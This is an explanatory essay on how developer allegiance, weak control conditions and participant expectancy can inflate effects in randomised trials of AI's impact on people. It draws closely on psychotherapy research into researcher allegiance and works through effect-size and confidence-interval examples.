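# Developer allegiance, control conditions and expectancy in studies of how AI affects people

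## What a study of AI's effect on people measures

Studies of AI's behavioural impact measure how using an AI system changes what people feel, believe, decide or do. Some set out to show a benefit, such as relief from depression or faster learning, while others look for harm, such as growing loneliness or new skill at dangerous laboratory work. In most, researchers give one group the AI system, give another group something else or nothing, and compare the two afterwards. Companies and governments increasingly rely on the results to decide which systems to release and under what rules, according to *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, for which Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running such experiments.

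Psychologists have run the same kind of experiment on talking therapies for decades. A therapy tends to look better when the researchers favour it, when the comparison group gets little or nothing, and when the participants expect to improve. If the same holds for AI, part of the effect a published study attributes to a chatbot comes from the study's setup.

### Comparing two groups

People change whether or not anyone treats them. About a third of untreated cases of depression clear up within six months, as Harrer, Cuijpers and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, point out. So a person who takes up a chatbot in a bad month and feels better by the summer has learned little about the chatbot. What the chatbot did for that person is the difference between two outcomes:

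effect = outcome with the chatbot − outcome without the chatbot

Only one of the two ever happens, so nobody can observe this difference for a single person.

In a randomised controlled trial, chance, usually a computer's random numbers, decides who gets the chatbot and who goes into the control group. With enough people, the two groups start out much alike in how ill they are, how motivated they are, how much they like technology, and everything else that nobody thought to measure. The control group's average result therefore shows roughly what would have happened, on average, to the chatbot group without the chatbot. The control condition is what the control group receives in place of the AI system.

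*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes these trials from two more familiar ways of testing AI. A benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful output. Neither method randomly assigns people to groups, so neither can show how access to the model affects people.

### A worked example

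In an invented trial, two hundred people with low mood fill in a questionnaire. Half of them use a chatbot for six weeks, the other half do something else, and then everyone fills in the questionnaire again. The chatbot group improves by 6 points on average and the control group by 3, a difference of 3 points.

Whether 3 points is a lot depends on how widely scores vary from person to person. The standard deviation measures that spread; suppose it is 6 points. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the effect size, d:

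d = (6 − 3) / 6 = 0.5

Standardized effect sizes such as Cohen's d have no units, so researchers can use them to compare trials that used different questionnaires. Some papers report Hedges' g, which is nearly the same number with a correction for small samples. A common rule of thumb counts 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, though *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises against using it without a reason specific to the field.

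Now leave the chatbot group alone and change only the control group's result.

| Chatbot group improves by | Control group improves by | Difference | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | −2 | −0.33 |

The chatbot, its users and their 6-point improvement are the same in every row, but the measured effect of the AI ranges from a large benefit to slight harm because the comparison changes. Each figure is correct for its own comparison, such as with waiting six weeks or with reading a good self-help book. A company that hopes to report a benefit therefore gains from a control group that does badly, while a company that hopes to report that its model gives no dangerous help gains from a control group that does well at the dangerous task without the model.

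The trial's result also depends partly on chance, because a different 200 people would have given a slightly different result. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 3-point difference runs from about 1.3 to 4.7 points, or from about 0.2 to 0.8 in units of d. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. With only 25 people in each group, the interval would run from about −0.3 to 6.3 points, and researchers could not rule out that the chatbot did nothing. A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so it does not widen when researchers pick a poor control condition.

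*StudentBench* (2026) assigned 2,383 people studying for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. AI and human tutoring produced statistically equivalent gains, so the AI tutors' effect relative to human tutors was about zero. The result still favors AI tutoring, because one AI tutor matched an expert human at roughly 918 times lower cost per percentage point of learning. The group without a tutor makes it possible to test whether people learn anything from the tutoring that they would not have learned anyway.

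One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made the same point about programmers. Software that completed lines of code existed before AI coding assistants, so the effect of an assistant is "always relative to something". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* turns this into a rule that any claim about results should specify the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the change with its confidence interval, the comparison and the period of the study. An author who cannot state a claim in this form has probably concluded too much.

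### Outcomes and safeguards

Many of these trials rely on self-reported outcomes, and there is hardly any other way to measure mood. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, researchers recruited 540 American adults with raised scores on standard questionnaires for anxiety or depression, then used the same questionnaires to judge whether an AI therapy app reduced symptoms more than a digital workbook did.

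When a study both measures performance and asks people about it, the two results can differ widely. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 software developers through 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had lengthened it by 19%. The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. A follow-up by METR, the research organisation behind the trial, found a much weaker effect among newly recruited developers. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that METR itself called this "very weak evidence", because the people who end up in such a trial may not be typical. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is a separate finding, and it matters for any study that relies on people's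 own reports.

Blinding means keeping the people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) credit the idea to Benjamin Franklin in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials. Franklin exposed mesmerism, a popular eighteenth-century healing technique, as a sham by blindfolding people so that they could not tell when he was applying it. In a drug trial, a dummy pill serves the same purpose as the blindfold. Researchers can also blind whoever scores the outcomes or analyses the data. Blinding the scorer gives no extra protection when the outcome is a self-report, because the participant is the scorer.

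Preregistration means publishing a trial's plan, including its main outcome, before the first participant joins. Without it, researchers can measure eight things and report only the two that came out well. A group of leading medical journals has required it for publication since 2005, but Harrer and colleagues cite surveys in which only 15 to 40% of recent psychotherapy trials had complied.

A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many trials, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. This reduces random error but does not remove a bias that all the trials share.

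### The kinds of study and who runs them

Mental health trials are the closest to psychotherapy research. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ordinary ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. Universities run many of these studies, sometimes together with the company that sells the product. Pinna, Galletta and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*, list Safespace Research AG among their affiliations, next to ETH Zürich and other universities. (Their study was an early test of feasibility, without random assignment.)

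Studies of companionship measure whether chatbots make people more or less lonely. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or doing an activity without AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people that compared text chatbots with voice chatbots, and personal conversations with impersonal ones. The team included staff of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

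Studies of advice measure whether people follow a chatbot's suggestions and how they fare afterwards. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Persuasion studies measure changes in opinion or behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by a team that included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared AI systems with debating champions and professional fundraisers in four experiments with 6,923 people. The outcomes included real money given to charity.

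Universities, independent institutes and AI laboratories all study AI's effects on learning and work. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM Team and the tutoring company Eedi tested Google's model on Eedi's platform. The study involved 165 pupils at five British secondary schools and compared the model with human tutors. The trial by Becker and colleagues studied AI's effect on work and was run by an organisation that does not sell the tools tested.

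The last kind concerns dangerous uplift. Uplift is the gain in a person's performance on a task from having access to AI, and the worry is that a model could enable a novice to, for example, handle a pathogen. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers gave novices real laboratory tasks, preregistered the trial and had independent judges assess the results. Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because it presupposes that performance goes up, while some studies find no gain or a loss.

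Their interviews also give a rough picture of who does this work. Seven of the 16 experts were from independent research institutions, six from universities, one from a government body and one from an AI company; one gave no affiliation type. Industry probably does more of this work than these numbers suggest, because only one industry researcher responded to repeated invitations. The experts discussed 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. They did not expect three of these studies to be made public, for reasons of security or commercial secrecy.

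### Why psychotherapy trials are a useful comparison

Psychotherapy and chatbot sessions both consist mostly of conversation, which makes blinding very hard. *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* explains that therapy works through talk between two people, so patient and therapist will almost certainly know which treatment it is. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said much the same about AI, since using the system is the treatment and participants can see that they are using it. Expectancy, which is what participants believe the treatment or its absence will do to them, can therefore affect results in both fields. Both also rely heavily on self-report.

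The inventor of a therapy often tests it, and may believe it is better than the alternatives or feel attached to it. Researchers call this allegiance. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* treats it as an ordinary human tendency to believe in one's own ideas, not as an attempt to rig results. Developer allegiance is the same belief or attachment in people who built the AI system under study, sell it, or are paid by its maker.

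Psychotherapy researchers have had longer to study their methods, and have run trials on trial design. Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, gave 185 problem drinkers the same self-help material, but told some that it was the treatment and others that they were on a waiting list for treatment. Research on AI's effects has little work of this kind to draw on yet, which is a reason both to borrow from therapy research and to check whether its findings apply to AI.

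### The argument

The case for worrying about AI studies on these grounds has four premises.

1. In therapy trials, researcher allegiance, weak control conditions and expectancy go with larger effects.
2. They do so at least partly by distorting results.
3. The same routes to distortion are open in studies of AI's effects on people.
4. Ordinary safeguards do not close those routes.

If all four hold, some of the effect that studies attribute to AI reflects who ran the study, what the control group got and what the participants believed.

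A person can accept the pattern in premise 1 and still reject the cause in premise 2. Researchers might come to favour a therapy because they have watched it work, in which case large effects would produce the allegiance. Premise 3 concerns opportunity, since someone in an AI study also chooses the control condition, writes the instructions and picks the outcome, and that person may work for the developer. The safeguards in premise 4 are random assignment, blinding and preregistration. The reasoning is that a team can assign people by chance, publish its plan in advance and follow it exactly, even when the plan includes a weak control group and participants who know which group they are in.

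Developer allegiance could lead a study to overstate or understate an effect. A developer attached to a product would like a trial of its benefits to show a large effect and a trial of its dangers to show none.

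## Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy trials

In 1975 the psychotherapy researcher Luborsky suggested that people who believe in one therapy could unintentionally distort a comparison between therapies (as described in Maddox and Berle, 2024, *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*). Dozens of meta-analyses have since examined whether trials tend to favour the therapy that the researchers favour. On average they do, but the strength of the association varies widely, and some reviews find none. Psychologists also disagree about what causes it.

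### What counts as allegiance

Many papers on researcher allegiance use Leykin and DeRubeis's definition, which covers belief in a treatment and in the theory behind it.

Researcher allegiance is separate from financial interest. *Improving the methodological quality of randomized clinical trials assessing psychotherapy* lists books, training courses, speaker's fees and paid advisory posts as financial conflicts of interest in therapy research. A researcher can believe in a therapy without earning anything from it. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and Evangelou (2015) point out in *Disclosure of researcher allegiance in meta-analyses and randomised controlled trials of psychotherapy* that such a researcher may still gain if the therapy comes to count as "evidence-based".

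Therapists in a trial have their own preferences, which matter most when the same therapists deliver both treatments, because they may deliver one with more conviction. Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2013), in *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?*, found 39 trials of this kind. Only one had measured the therapists' preferences, and another five mentioned some attempt to control for them. The researchers' allegiance strongly predicted the result in trials without any such attempt. It did not in the others, but that finding is fragile because it rests on at most six trials. The overall pattern fits the idea that researchers pick therapists who share their views.

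Competence is better treated separately from allegiance, because patients may really do better with a skilled therapist. The two often overlap, since people who develop a therapy usually know it best, and in 1999 Hollon even defined allegiance as interest and expertise in one treatment and neither in the other. If experts deliver therapy A and beginners deliver therapy B, the trial can correctly show whether A delivered by experts beats B delivered by beginners, but not whether A is the better therapy.

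### How researchers detect it

Psychotherapy researchers almost never state their allegiance when they report trials. Dragioti and colleagues examined 1,198 randomised trials from 146 meta-analyses published up to 2012, and rated 793 of the trials as allegiant. Researchers disclosed their allegiance in just 25 of those 793 trials and took account of it in the analysis of one, but they named their funders in 71%. Of the meta-analyses, 25 mentioned allegiance and six tested for its effects, while 50 had an author who had also co-written one of the allegiant trials under review.

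Other people therefore have to infer allegiance. Most use the reprint method, in which coders read a published paper, mainly its introduction and methods, for signs of a preference. Dragioti and colleagues scored allegiance from 0 to 5 and checked the reference list for earlier papers by the trial team that supported the treatment.

| Score | Sign of allegiance | Trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | An author developed the treatment and trained or supervised the therapists | 74 |
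| 4 | An author developed the treatment but did not train or supervise | 458 |
| 3 | An author advocated the treatment and trained or supervised | 85 |
| 2 | An author advocated the treatment only, or gave it better trained therapists | 88 |
| 1 | The paper explains one treatment more fully than the other | 88 |
| 0 | No apparent preference | 142 |

The remaining 263 papers gave too little information for a score. Any score from 1 to 5 counted as allegiance, so the 793 allegiant trials include 88 whose only sign of it was a fuller description of one treatment. That is weak evidence that the researchers favored the treatment, since a new therapy needs more explanation than a familiar one.

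Another problem with the reprint method is that authors often write their papers after they have seen the results, so an enthusiastic introduction may result from the findings. Berman and colleagues tested this in 1985 by comparing researchers' current papers with their earlier ones. According to Maddox and Berle, they found no significant difference in the signs of allegiance, which is somewhat reassuring.

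Coders can avoid that problem by recording only whether an author invented the treatment, because a trial's results cannot change who invented it. But they then miss researchers who strongly believe in a treatment they didn't invent, such as the inventor's former students. Asking people directly can reveal beliefs that researchers never publish. Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, had researchers rate their own allegiances and had colleagues who knew them well rate them too. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately. Researchers may not notice their own bias, or may not want to admit it, and colleagues may be guessing.

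Researchers who study allegiance have preferences too. Bruce Wampold, who devised the 0-to-5 scale with colleagues, champions the view that all psychotherapies work through the same common factors and that allegiance explains any differences between them. National Elf Service's *Researcher allegiance*, a commentary on the disclosure study, points out that the scale therefore reflects an allegiance itself.

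### How strong the association is

The best-known figure in this literature comes from Luborsky and colleagues, who reviewed 29 comparisons between treatments. They measured allegiance from the papers, from the researchers' colleagues and from the researchers themselves. Together the three measures explained 69% of the variance in outcomes.

An "outcome" here is the difference between two therapies in one study, and the variance describes how much that difference changes from study to study. So the figure does not mean that 69% of patients' improvement came from allegiance, or that 69% of a therapy's benefit is false. The same 69% can correspond to a large or small shift in results, depending on how widely the studies differ. Explaining 69% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.83. If the differences between therapies have a standard deviation of 0.3, in units of d, a study one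 standard deviation above average on allegiance would tend to favour the preferred therapy by an extra 0.25. If the differences had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the extra would be 0.08.

Twenty-nine comparisons is also a small sample for three measures. Three measures unrelated to the outcomes would explain about 11% of the variance on average in a sample that size, so chance fitting cannot account for most of the 69%, but the true figure could be much lower. Even an accurate figure would not show that allegiance caused the differences in outcomes.

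Later work found a weaker association. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) pooled 30 meta-analyses and accounted for trials that appeared in more than one of them. The average correlation between allegiance and outcome was 0.262, which when squared gives about 7% of the variance, a tenth of Luborsky's figure. The correlation persisted across different treatments, patient groups and ways of measuring allegiance. But it varied with whether the meta-analysts themselves were attached to the hypothesis that allegiance biases results, so readers have reason to treat the average with the same caution as a developer's trial of a new therapy.

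These reviews mostly cover trials that compare one therapy with another. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, instead examined only trials that compared a therapy with usual care, a placebo, a waiting list, medication or no treatment. They drew 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the trials that had an allegiant author with those that did not, and expressed the result as a relative odds ratio.

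The odds of recovery are the number of people who recover divided by the number who do not. If 50 of 100 treated patients recover, the odds are 1. If 25 of 100 control patients recover, the odds are one third. The odds ratio is 1 divided by one third, or 3. Then:

relative odds ratio = odds ratio in allegiant trials / odds ratio in other trials

A value above 1 means the therapy looked better in the allegiant trials. The overall value was 1.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.66. (The abstract misprints the p-value, 0.030, as 0.30.) In the example, the odds ratio would rise from 3 to 3.93, and about 57 treated patients in 100 would recover instead of 50.

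Dragioti and colleagues themselves describe this as a 30% inflation of effect sizes, and others have repeated the phrase. It is wrong as a general statement, because an odds ratio is not an effect size in the sense of d. To combine trials, they converted standardised differences into odds ratios, and the usual conversion also runs the other way:

d ≈ ln(odds ratio) / 1.81

A relative odds ratio of 1.31 adds about 0.15 to d, since ln(1.31) is 0.27. The addition is the same whatever the starting value of d, so the percentage increase depends on that value.

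| d in non-allegiant trials | d in allegiant trials | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 19% |

The "30% larger" figure is right for a medium-sized effect. But for a therapy with no effect, allegiance would create an apparent benefit of 0.15, which can't be expressed as a percentage increase. The confidence interval, converted in the same way, runs from 0.02 to 0.28, so the average inflation could be trivial or larger than what most people would call a small effect.

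The meta-analyses behind this average also disagreed. The therapy looked better with allegiance in 18 of the 30 and worse in 12. For cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches patients to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, the relative odds ratio was 1.07, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.34. This effect is not significant, but the interval just includes the overall value of 1.31, so the result does not show that CBT trials are free of the problem. An older re-analysis by Gaffan and colleagues is consistent with CBT trials having improved. In depression trials from before 1987, allegiance predicted half of the difference between cognitive therapy and the treatments it was compared with, but it had no strong effect in later trials.

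Dragioti and colleagues also split the trials by level of allegiance. The highest figure, 2.39 (interval 1.15 to 4.99, from six meta-analyses), came from trials in which an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. Trials with weaker signs of allegiance, such as advocacy without authorship, had a figure of 0.64, which is in the opposite direction but not significant. If the difference is real, the association comes mainly from developers who run their own trials, and simply favouring a therapy matters much less.

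### Reviews since 2023

Two recent reviews weaken the case for an allegiance effect. Maddox and Berle reviewed 20 trials of cognitive processing therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), with 3,036 participants. They scored allegiance to each treatment on a seven-item scale and subtracted one score from the other. In the 17 trials that compared the therapy with another intervention or usual treatment, each extra point of difference in allegiance was associated with an effect only 0.07 larger, and the interval from −0.05 to 0.19 included zero.

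Maddox and Berle fairly conclude that there is no evidence of undue influence in this literature, but they go too far in saying that the result "provides confidence" in the therapy's benefit. The average difference in allegiance was less than one point, so there was little allegiance to study in these trials. For a three-point difference, the same estimate would imply an effect 0.21 larger, and the upper end of the interval would imply one 0.57 larger.

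The other review, *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, covered 50 studies that compared humanistic therapies, which centre on an empathic relationship and the client's own experience, with other approaches. Allegiance made a significant difference to two of five outcomes, interpersonal problems (measured in only nine studies) and symptoms at follow-up. On symptoms at follow-up, humanistic therapy trailed by 0.37 standard deviations when the researchers' allegiance was against it and by 0.16 when it was not, or was unclear. Allegiance shifted the result by nearly as much at the end of treatment (0.18), but that shift was not significant. The review's conclusion of "no clear evidence" is accurate, but its main result looks more like an uncertain effect than no effect. Most of its trials were high quality, and allegiance may matter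 less in those.

An earlier re-analysis, Goldberg and Tucker's *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders*, gives clearer evidence of an allegiance effect. Goldberg and Tucker started from the odd finding that therapies based on mindfulness meditation beat some active control treatments but not established ones. According to Maddox and Berle's summary, mindfulness had no advantage over other treatments in trials where allegiance was absent or balanced.

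### Bias or good judgement

None of these associations shows that allegiance affects trial results. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* points out that researchers may come to favour a therapy because earlier trials showed that it worked. On this view, known as the true efficacy hypothesis, the favoured therapy does better because it is more effective. If so, correcting the results for allegiance would remove a real difference between treatments and make the evidence less accurate.

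Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested whether allegiance predicts outcomes only because it follows real differences between therapies. If so, it should not predict outcomes when therapies work equally well. They therefore looked only at comparisons between different versions of trauma-focused therapy for PTSD, which work about equally well. Across 29 comparisons from 20 studies, allegiance still explained 12% of the variance in outcomes.

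This is the best argument against the simple form of the true efficacy hypothesis, but it assumes that the therapies really are equal. The results of the 29 comparisons also differed little, so 12% of that variance is small in absolute terms. And a team might get better results with its favourite version because it delivers that version more skilfully, in which case the patients' extra improvement is real even though the therapies would work equally well if delivered with equal skill.

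A year earlier, *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (Munder, Gerger and colleagues, 2011) had found that allegiance was more strongly associated with results in trials with weaker methods, across 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or PTSD. If researchers simply favoured the therapies that worked better, allegiance should predict results equally well in careful and careless trials. Differences in the treatments' "conceptual quality" (roughly, whether each was a properly worked-out therapy) explained part of the association. Allegiant researchers tended to compare their preferred therapy with a less credible one.

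That result supports the bias explanation and suggests how the bias works. But it is a correlation, and the coders had to judge allegiance and quality from what the trial investigators chose to report.

Zimmerman and Marcus (2024), in *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, assembled 19 pairs of studies. Both studies in a pair compared the same two therapies for the same disorder, but one team favoured therapy A and the other favoured therapy B. If A is truly better, both teams should find A better. If each team finds its own therapy better, or one does and the other finds a tie, allegiance is the likelier explanation. Ten of the 19 pairs fitted this bias pattern. The dissertation behind the paper, *ALLEGIANCE ASSOCIATION OR BIAS?* (Zimmerman, 2021), reported that five of the seven most closely matched pairs fitted it, and that true differences in efficacy best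 explained a minority of pairs.

Ten of 19 is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because chance can produce the same pattern. If A is better and each trial has a 50% chance of detecting it, then in a quarter of pairs the team that favours A would report a win and the team that favours B would report a tie, even without bias. Zimmerman's main outcome was the trial authors' conclusions, so some of the pattern may come from how teams described their data rather than how their patients fared. A clinician who reads only the conclusions would be misled just as much either way.

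Wilson and colleagues (2011) examined allegiance more directly by comparing one trial's results at two sites that declared different allegiances. Maddox and Berle report that outcomes did not differ between the sites. This is only one trial, but it shows that researchers with opposing allegiances can work on the same study without getting opposing results.

Allegiance probably distorts some trials, and the 2012 result does not fit the claim that allegiance is only a by-product of good judgement. Nobody has worked out how much of the average correlation comes from distortion, how much from skill and how much from researchers who were right all along.

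### How a preference can change a result

People who run a trial can favour one side at every stage, often without noticing. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) illustrate this in *Biases in research* with published trials. They chose the examples to make a point, so these show how such bias could happen but not how often it does.

A trial's organisers choose what their favoured therapy is compared with. A waiting list is easy to outperform, and a weakened version of another therapy can be nearly as easy. In a 2010 trial for adolescents with PTSD, Gilboa-Schechtman and colleagues compared CBT with psychodynamic therapy, which works on a patient's underlying emotional conflicts, but did not allow the psychodynamic therapists to address the trauma directly. Existing psychodynamic treatments for PTSD focus on the trauma, so the therapists could follow their instructions perfectly and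 still deliver a poor version of their therapy. The strength of a placebo can also depend on who runs the trial. Dush and colleagues reviewed trials of a method invented by Meichenbaum and found that the placebo groups did considerably worse, and the method better, when Meichenbaum ran the study.

Researchers' allegiance can also affect how therapists are trained and supervised. In the PTSD trial, the CBT therapists had five days of training with a world expert, while the psychodynamic therapists had two days with one of the trial's authors. In a 2009 trial for borderline personality disorder, Cottraux and colleagues gave therapists three two-day workshops in cognitive therapy and ten hours of role-play in the supportive therapy they compared it with. The same therapists delivered both treatments, and all had diplomas in CBT. Random assignment does not remove these differences between the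 treatments. One remedy is to have supporters of each therapy train and supervise the therapists who deliver it.

Researchers also decide what to measure and how often. A questionnaire about negative thoughts may favour a therapy that targets them, and more measures mean more chances of a favourable result. Cottraux and colleagues found no significant difference on their main outcome at any point. They also ran 39 tests on secondary outcomes, 13 at each of three assessments, and six favoured cognitive therapy. If the two therapies were equally effective, about one of the 39 tests would favour cognitive therapy by chance at the usual significance threshold. Six is more than that, but the tests reused the same patients, so a group that happened to do better by chance could produce several significant results. In the published conclusion, the researchers stressed cognitive therapy's earlier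 effects on hopelessness and impulsivity and its better long-term results on global measures.

Researchers' preferences can affect their analysis even when the data are fixed. The clearest evidence comes from outside psychotherapy. *158 scientists used the same data, but their politics predicted the results* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of immigration research in which researchers independently answered the same question with the same dataset, and their conclusions tended to match the political beliefs they already held. None of them could have influenced the participants or chosen a weak comparison, so the differences must have arisen in the analysis and interpretation. Therapy trials usually leave researchers less freedom, especially when the team has published its analysis plan in advance.

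Finally, a team can decide not to publish. Suppose 40 teams run flawless trials of two equally good therapies, and half the teams favour each one. By chance, some teams' favourites will win and others will lose. If the disappointed teams don't publish, the published trials will show a strong association between allegiance and outcome, even though none of them has a flaw. Yoder and colleagues planned to look for this by searching grant applications for signs of allegiance and checking which trials with negative results were never published. Their findings had not been published when Maddox and Berle wrote in 2024.

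## Developer allegiance in studies of AI products

The maker of an AI product can affect what researchers learn about it, even if nobody on the research team particularly favors the product. After a trial of a commercial chatbot is published, the company may change the model and keep the conversation logs private, which makes the trial hard to check or repeat. By contrast, a psychologist who doubts a published trial of cognitive therapy can get the manual, train some therapists and run the trial again.

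### Conviction, money and control

The phrase "developer bias" covers three things that can occur separately. Conviction is the belief that the product works, which therapy researchers call allegiance. Money means salaries, shares, grants and fees. Control is the power to decide who gets access, which version of the model participants use, who sees the logs and who may publish.

Developer allegiance requires belief in the product, so an enthusiastic employee has it but a sceptical one does not. It can exist without a financial tie, as when an academic invents a therapy chatbot, believes in it and gives it away. A statistician whom a company pays to analyse its product once has a financial tie but may think the product is useless. Control over the product is another form of developer involvement, and it can distort a result without any allegiance. For example, a university team that studies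 ChatGPT through ordinary accounts might have no tie to OpenAI, but OpenAI can still replace the model halfway through the study.

Disclosure rules handle financial conflicts of interest better than other kinds. Hopewell and colleagues count personal allegiances as well as company ties as conflicts, and define a conflict as a risk of undue influence, not proof of wrongdoing. Medical research gives reason to take the risk seriously. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial plans, cites a study of 190 trials that found more positive results in trials with declared conflicts. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research which found that, compared with studies without industry money, those paid for entirely by industry were seven times more likely to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.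 As with allegiance in therapy trials, some of this may reflect good judgement, since companies have reason to fund trials of products that already look promising.

### What changes when software delivers the treatment

In therapy trials, some of the distortion seems to arise during treatment delivery. Dragioti and colleagues compared trials that checked whether therapists delivered the treatment as intended with trials that did not. The relative odds ratio for allegiance was 1.54 in trials without the check (interval 1.01 to 2.35) and 0.99 in trials with it (0.62 to 1.56). The intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that allegiance works partly through uneven delivery. They excluded web-based treatments, so their figures don't show how much of the association remains when software delivers the treatment.

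Therapist enthusiasm is mostly not a factor in chatbot trials, because a chatbot runs no better when its inventor supervises the trial. Company staff can still convey their own enthusiasm to participants if they recruit them, introduce the app or send reminders. If the comparison is a human tutor or therapist, the research team still chooses and trains that person.

Developers steer a chatbot with a system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally don't see. A team could spend months refining the prompt for its own chatbot and give the competing model a single line, which would resemble the unequal training of therapists in the trial for adolescents with PTSD. Refining a prompt is reasonable in itself, and if the company sells the refined version, buyers want to know what that version does. But the comparison is unfair if only one side's prompt is refined.

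Developers can also choose the model version and the tasks. They know from their logs what users do with the product and where it fails, so they can pick tasks that suit it. The choice of outcome can matter just as much. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Researchers studying fact-checking notes on Twitter measured how much engagement with a post fell after a note appeared, but most of the sharing had already happened by then. If they had measured total sharing, before and after the note, they would have reached a very different conclusion.

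Companies also have millions of users and can try out study designs in private before they announce one. Suppose a chatbot has no effect and a company privately runs 20 small trials. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Publishing only that trial would mislead readers. Registering a new trial and collecting new data would fix this, because the chance of a significant benefit would again be only 2.5%. But if the private trials showed that the product looks best against a weak control group after two weeks, a registered trial with that design would still favor the product.

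Therapy researchers sometimes leave disappointing trials unpublished, and companies can do so more easily. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that technology companies usually bind their scientists with non-disclosure agreements and require them to get approval before publishing. *Patient Engagement with Conversational Agents in Health Applications 2016–2022* found only 14 randomised trials of health chatbots worldwide, and signs that trials with poor results had gone unpublished. The usual test for unpublished trials checks whether small trials report suspiciously large effects, and it is weak with only 14 trials.

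### What trials with developer involvement report

The largest count of developer involvement comes from *Clinical Trials for Digital Health Interventions*, an umbrella review (a review of other reviews) covering 229 randomised trials of apps, websites and other digital tools for nutrition, maternal health, mental health and sleep. Developers were directly involved in 73% of the trials. The odds of a statistically significant result were 1.23 times as high in those trials as in independent ones (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.31). If 50% of the independent trials had significant results, about 55% of the trials involving developers would.

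That interval is too narrow to come from 229 trials. About 167 of them had developer involvement and 62 did not. If each trial counts as one observation, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio cannot be smaller than

√(4/167 + 4/62) ≈ 0.30

and the interval around 1.23 would run from about 0.7 to 2.2. The published interval implies a standard error of 0.03, a tenth of that. The likely reason is that the analysis weighted trials by sample size, so that a trial with 1,000 participants counted as something like 1,000 results when it is only one. Another figure in the abstract supports this reading. Developer-involved trials had 2.47 times the odds of preregistration, with a p-value of 0.004, which implies a standard error of 0.31, just what 229 trials should give.

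Weighting can change the estimate, since a few very large trials may dominate it, and the abstract reports no unweighted odds ratio for significant results. So the review shows that developers are involved in most of these trials, but is weak evidence that their trials have more favorable results.

The 1.23 is also a different kind of number from the 1.31 that Dragioti and colleagues found for therapy, which compared patients' odds of a good outcome. The 1.23 compares trials' odds of reaching significance, which depend heavily on trial size. If a product has a true effect of d = 0.2, a trial with 50 people per group has about a 17% chance of a significant result, compared with about 81% for a trial with 400 per group. Companies that can afford bigger trials would therefore report significant results more often even without bias. Many of these products are also simple apps and websites, so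 the figure may not apply to general AI models, whose makers have far more control over what outsiders can test.

The higher rate of preregistration counts against the idea that developers run sloppier trials, but we can learn little from it about the choices they make before registering.

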